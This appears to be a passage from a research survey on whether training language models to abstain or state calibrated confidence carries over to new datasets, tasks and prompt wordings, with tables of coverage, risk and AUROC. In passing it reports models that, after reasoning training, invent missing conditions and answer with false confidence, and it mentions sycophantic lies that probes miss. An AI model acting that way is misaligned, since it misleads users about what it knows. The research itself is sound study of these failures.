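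A test with unanswerable questions also needs answerable ones, or a model that refuses everything gets full marks. *AbstentionBench*, a test by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), covers many reasons to abstain. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) draws balanced sets from it, such as 133 solvable and 133 unanswerable mathematics questions, so a model that always abstains is right half the time.

### From TriviaQA to NQ-Open

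Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test on a second dataset of the same kind in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, then tested it on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google.

Four variants used reinforcement learning to teach the model to answer or abstain. All four were trained on the same 504 questions, with a threshold of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90 in the prompt.

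- Variant A compared replies in groups of four and practised each question at one threshold.
- Variant B did the same with groups of eight.
- Variant C used groups of eight and practised each question at all three thresholds.
- Variant D used C's prompts but always charged the penalty for a threshold of 0.75.

In a fifth approach, Terven and colleagues left the model's answers unchanged and trained a selector, a version of the same model with a LoRA adapter, to judge them. They trained it on 8,000 answers labelled right or wrong, then calibrated it on 500 other TriviaQA questions. For comparison, they used the same 500 questions to calibrate a plain filter based on the original model's P(True). They did not recalibrate either one for NQ-Open.

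The table averages scores over two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, not used in the reinforcement learning. Results for trained methods are also averaged over three training runs. At threshold t, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention scores 0. This is the usual scoring rule multiplied by 1 − t.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | Selective risk | Score | NQ-Open coverage | Selective risk | Score |
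|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Variant A | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.009 | 12.8% | 55.6% | −0.038 |
| Variant B | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.001 | 12.5% | 54.1% | −0.036 |
| Variant C | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Variant D | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −0.077 |
| P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
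| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. At t = 0.65, both had coverage of about 40%, but the risk was 16.2% for the selector and 23.0% for the filter. At t = 0.85, the filter showed two of its 2,000 answers, while the selector showed 21%. As a control, Terven and colleagues used the 8,000 labels only to rescale P(True). The rescaled P(True) scored no better than the plain filter, so the selector must have learned something new about the answers.

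On NQ-Open, the selector again scored higher than the filter on average, but lower than always abstaining. About 54% of its answers were right at t = 0.65 and about 66% at t = 0.85, so its accuracy was below both thresholds.

Some of the abstention training also carried over in the reinforcement-learning variants. On NQ-Open, they cut coverage from 57% to between 10% and 23%, and their selective risk fell too, which wouldn't happen if they abstained at random. But none of them beat the baseline on NQ-Open, and only C did on TriviaQA.

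The comparisons between variants were inconclusive. C scored 0.036 higher than D on TriviaQA, but D scored higher in one of the three runs, and the 99% interval for the difference is −0.022 to +0.084. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by about two points for both variants, although only C's reward depended on the threshold. Three runs are too few to conclude that the variants are equally good.

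Grading errors make the NQ-Open result less certain. A program marked an answer right only if it matched a listed one. An annotator reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that the program had marked 40 right answers wrong. Correcting them moved the selector's NQ-Open score from −0.012 to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to +0.006. Only half of the reviewed responses came from NQ-Open, so a full regrade could raise the score above zero. The experiment establishes neither a benefit nor harm on NQ-Open.

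### Why the threshold slips

The selector's ranking transferred fairly well to the new dataset, with an AUROC of 0.79 on NQ-Open compared with 0.85 on TriviaQA. The original P(True) reached only 0.65 on NQ-Open. The selector's probabilities transferred much less well than its ranking.

Based on the coverage and risk at the two thresholds, answers that the selector rated between 0.65 and 0.85 were right about 79% of the time on TriviaQA but only about 49% on NQ-Open.

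A change in difficulty can produce this by itself. Suppose that right answers get the same spread of scores on both datasets, and so do wrong answers. The AUROC then stays the same, but the odds that an answer with a given score is right change in proportion to the overall odds:

new odds = old odds × (overall odds on the new dataset ÷ overall odds on the old one).

The untrained model was right on 57% of the TriviaQA questions it answered and 26% of the NQ-Open ones, or odds of 1.33 and 0.35. A score that corresponded to 79% accuracy on TriviaQA has odds of 3.7. Multiplying these by the ratio 0.35/1.33 gives odds of 0.97 on NQ-Open, or about 49% accuracy. The match with the observed figure is partly luck, because the overall odds come from a different prompt and the AUROC fell somewhat. Even so, harder questions seem to explain most of the drop in accuracy.

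Moon's filter shows how the direction of the change matters. It was calibrated on TriviaQA and then applied to PopQA, whose questions are often obscure. There it answered 29% of the questions at t = 0.75 and scored below the always-abstain baseline. At k = 3, it also scored about 28 points per 100 questions less than the same models did when a line in the prompt let them reply "I abstain".

The filter instead erred toward withholding answers when it was calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA. It beat the prompt line by about 21 points per 100 questions at t = 0.5, but there was no clear difference at t = 0.75. A developer who can't label questions from the new domain is therefore safer calibrating on questions harder than the ones users will ask, though the filter will then withhold some right answers.

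Labels from the new domain can be used to recalibrate the threshold, but the benefit may be small. On NQ-Open, the answers that Terven's selector rated above 0.85 were right 66% of the time, just enough for a threshold of 0.65, and they covered only 4.3% of the questions. Recalibrating the cut-off to about 0.85 would have reduced a small loss to roughly zero.

### From one task to another

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR, which rewards models for stating their confidence accurately, on tasks unlike those used in training. They trained one model on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs missing and tested it on six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science. They trained another on mathematics and tested it on five datasets covering other kinds of tasks.

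The table compares RLCR with three ways of getting confidence estimates for a model trained only for accuracy: asking the model, training a second 7-billion-parameter model to classify its answers, and fitting a probe.

| Trained on | Source of confidence | AUROC, same task | AUROC, other tasks | Calibration error, same task | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Stated, accuracy reward | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
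| HotpotQA | Second model | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | Probe | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Stated, accuracy reward | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Second model | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | Probe | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

After training on HotpotQA, RLCR ranked answers almost as well on the other tasks as on HotpotQA, but its calibration error was seven times as high. It was still better calibrated than the untrained model, whose error on the same six datasets was 0.40. The second model did best on mathematics but lost most of its ranking ability elsewhere, which is evidence against training a filter on one task and using it on many.

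Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for RLCR's advantage. The model reasons about its uncertainty before stating it, its confidence has to adjust as its answers improve during training, and the same network produces both the answers and the confidence. They also found the pattern in two other models. With Qwen3-8B, the AUROC on other tasks was 0.59 before training, 0.62 after training for accuracy and 0.71 after RLCR.

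They also tried rewarding abstention directly by giving half credit for "I don't know". When they then told this model never to abstain and to state its confidence, its AUROC on the other tasks was 0.59 and its calibration error was 0.35. Training it to abstain at one threshold had taught it little about finer degrees of confidence.

The averages don't show the large differences between datasets. Every method answered roughly 90% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, so a model that always reports 85% to 100% confidence looks well calibrated there by coincidence.

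Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to state its confidence on mathematics problems, tested it on SimpleQA and described the result as a "transferable meta-skill". The R-Tuning paper had earlier called the ability to refuse a meta-skill.

Their figures also allow a comparison with the always-abstain baseline. They report how often each model either showed a right answer or withheld a wrong one at a cut-off of 0.5. Subtracting the share of all answers that were wrong from this rate gives the score at k = 1. The table includes a version that takes its confidence from the critic, a network that estimates expected reward during training.

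| Version of Qwen3-4B | AUROC, mathematics | Score per 100 | AUROC, SimpleQA | Score per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.72 | −37 | 0.56 | −80 |
| Trained to state confidence | 0.90 | +18 | 0.70 | −40 |
| Critic's estimate | 0.88 | +18 | 0.73 | −73 |

Training on mathematics clearly improved the ranking of answers to factual questions and halved the loss. But the model answered under 6% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and its score of −40 was far below the zero it would get by abstaining on every question. The critic's values ranked the SimpleQA answers slightly better than the stated confidence did, but they led to much worse decisions about when to abstain because they were far too high.

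Wu and colleagues report that the trained model's calibration error is almost equal to that of much larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both are about 0.45, which is poor. After training on mathematics, the model was better at distinguishing its more doubtful answers from its less doubtful ones in the new domain, but it still overestimated how often it answered questions about obscure facts correctly.

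### From one reason for abstaining to another

RLCR's HotpotQA training also carried over to a different source of uncertainty. The model trained on questions whose supporting paragraphs were missing, and its confidence scores still tended to rank correct answers above wrong ones on a mix of tasks that included recalling facts from memory. But it always answered, so the test doesn't show that it would have abstained when it should.

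Liang and colleagues trained Abstain-R1 to refuse questions that lack necessary information, then tested it on two benchmarks it had not seen. It improved modestly on Abstain-QA, where refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, while wrongful refusals of answerable ones rose only from 15.3% to 16.8%. On SelfAware, refusals rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but the reported figure covers only unanswerable questions, so the model might have refused more answerable ones too.

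The two benchmarks were new datasets, but they may not have contained new kinds of question. Abstain-R1's supervised training had covered mathematics, life sciences, reading comprehension, world knowledge and several other fields. Its reinforcement learning then used mathematics problems from the collection of 50,000 pairs in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* by Song, Shi and Zhao (2025). About 30% of the problems in training were unanswerable.

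Song and colleagues built the collection because ordinary reinforcement learning has a harmful side effect. According to Liang and colleagues, models trained this way may invent a missing condition and answer with high confidence. Liang and colleagues saw something similar when they left the unanswerable questions out of training. The model's refusal rate on such questions fell from 9.4% before training to 4.4% after.

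*AbstentionBench* also supports this. Damani and colleagues summarise its main result as reasoning training often making abstention worse. Results in the Abstain-R1 paper are consistent with this. DeepSeek-R1, which had extensive reasoning training, refused fewer unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-V3 on all three benchmarks, most clearly on Abstain-QA (9.1% against 31.2%). It also wrongly refused fewer answerable questions, so it was more likely to answer in general.

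Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested abstention training more directly in *When Silence Is Golden*. They trained models on TimeQA, a set of questions about time, some of which have no answer for the period specified. One such question is who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967, after her divorce in 1965. They then tested the models on SQuAD, HellaSwag and MMLU, which don't require reasoning about time.

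Supervised fine-tuning on the easier TimeQA questions helped the 7-billion-parameter model most on SQuAD. The trained model abstained on 1,062 of the 1,531 unanswerable questions, up from 193, and wrongly abstained on 330 answerable ones, up from 19. Like TimeQA, SQuAD supplies a passage that may not contain the answer. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the model made 26 more justified abstentions and 90 more unjustified ones.

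After the same training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model made fewer justified abstentions on SQuAD (1,052 instead of 1,266), which contradicts Zhou and colleagues' description of the improvement in justified abstentions as consistent across both model sizes. It also made far fewer unjustified abstentions (665 instead of 1,047), so it had become less cautious and slightly more selective.

Reinforcement learning on the easier questions made the small model less willing to abstain, the opposite of what was intended, and this carried over strongly to new datasets. The model abstained on only 11 of the 1,531 unanswerable SQuAD questions. The reward, which gave 2 points for a fully correct answer, 1 for a justified abstention and nothing for an error, helps to explain this. Under that reward, a model with an even chance of solving an answerable question should abstain only if the question is more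 likely than not to be unanswerable, and only 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable. When Zhou and colleagues raised that share to 50%, the model abstained on everything.

### From one wording to another

A model trained to abstain can fail to do so even on the same questions if the prompt changes. When Moon asked for a short reply, one such model answered nearly everything. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned to refuse behaved inconsistently when someone paraphrased the question.

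Prompt wording can also make transfer look worse than it is. Damani and colleagues trained one version of their mathematics model on worked examples before RLCR. On other tasks its accuracy was 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. In many replies the model reasoned its way to the right answer but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to put numbers there without a reason raised accuracy to 49.8%, though AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62.

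Probes can also fail when the wording changes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple true and false statements and tested them on versions containing "not". In layers 4 to 10, a probe that was almost perfect on the original statements had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones. It scored nearly every false statement above the true ones, so a filter built on it would show wrong answers and withhold correct ones. Probes from the middle layers still worked well on the negated statements.

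### Whether probes find a general signal of correctness

If models had one internal signal of correctness for all tasks, a developer could train a probe once and use it everywhere. Tests of this idea have had conflicting results, partly because they differ in how similar the new tasks are to the ones the probe was trained on.

Probes transfer best between similar tasks. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would solve problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and tested it on OlympiadBench, which has much harder ones. At every abstention rate, it was nearly as accurate as a probe trained on OlympiadBench. A probe trained on OlympiadBench and tested on GSM8K transferred slightly less well but still beat every baseline.

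Transfer from factual questions to arithmetic is harder. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained a probe on TriviaQA to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. The probe transferred to the other datasets better than the baselines did, except on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, where no method predicted success well.

Some probes fail to transfer even from one set of factual questions to another. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted probes to TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and applied them to three other datasets. The average AUROC for the eight models ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Probes trained on each of those datasets worked well there, so the models did represent correctness, but along a different direction in their activations. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that most pairs of its probes pointed in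 very different directions, and that transfer succeeded only between aligned probes.

Training on several datasets together may help. In *The Confidence Manifold*, it raised AUROC by 23 to 42 percentage points on datasets left out of training, in three models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the others but missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each, but this is a weaker test because the probe had already seen every domain.

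*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* instead concludes that a larger mixture of tasks doesn't solve the problem. The studies used different models, datasets and layers, so the disagreement remains unresolved. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) tests whether training on a single dataset could be enough if misleading features of the answers are removed.

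### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measure different things. The favourable claims about RLCR and Wu's model rest mainly on how well answers are ranked and on improvement over an untrained model. The unfavourable result for Terven's selector comes from comparing its final decisions with never answering. The same model can produce both kinds of result. The selector ranked NQ-Open answers better than P(True) did but still lost points, and Wu's model did the same on SimpleQA.

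*You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained a score for "cannot answer" on αNLI, a test of everyday reasoning, and applied it to HellaSwag, where it still had an AUROC of 0.93. But the choice among the possible answers and the rule that turned scores into decisions both got worse. In another transfer, from MuSiQue to HellaSwag, the trained system scored 0.682, less than the 0.702 that the unmodified model reached when its prompt offered abstention as an option.

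*AbstentionBench* and Song and colleagues show the effects of reasoning training that rewards answers and gives no credit for abstaining. Their findings are a reason to include abstention in later training, but they are not evidence that abstention training fails to carry over to new domains.

Other negative evidence concerns abstention training itself. According to Luo and colleagues, *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that abstention learned through instruction tuning transfers poorly across domains and models. The uneven results from TimeQA are consistent with this. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to give a particular reply to particular kinds of question, so there is less reason to expect it to work on unfamiliar kinds than a score trained to track correctness.

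Even with these distinctions, at least two results conflict. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR raised AUROC on six new datasets from 0.54 to 0.68. In the RLSR experiments described in the previous section, RLCR made selection at 10% coverage worse than it was with the untrained model, also on six new datasets. The two teams trained their own models and used different measures. AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, while 10% coverage includes only the answers the model is most confident in. A confidence score can improve overall and still rank those answers badly, and they are the only ones a user sees at a strict threshold.
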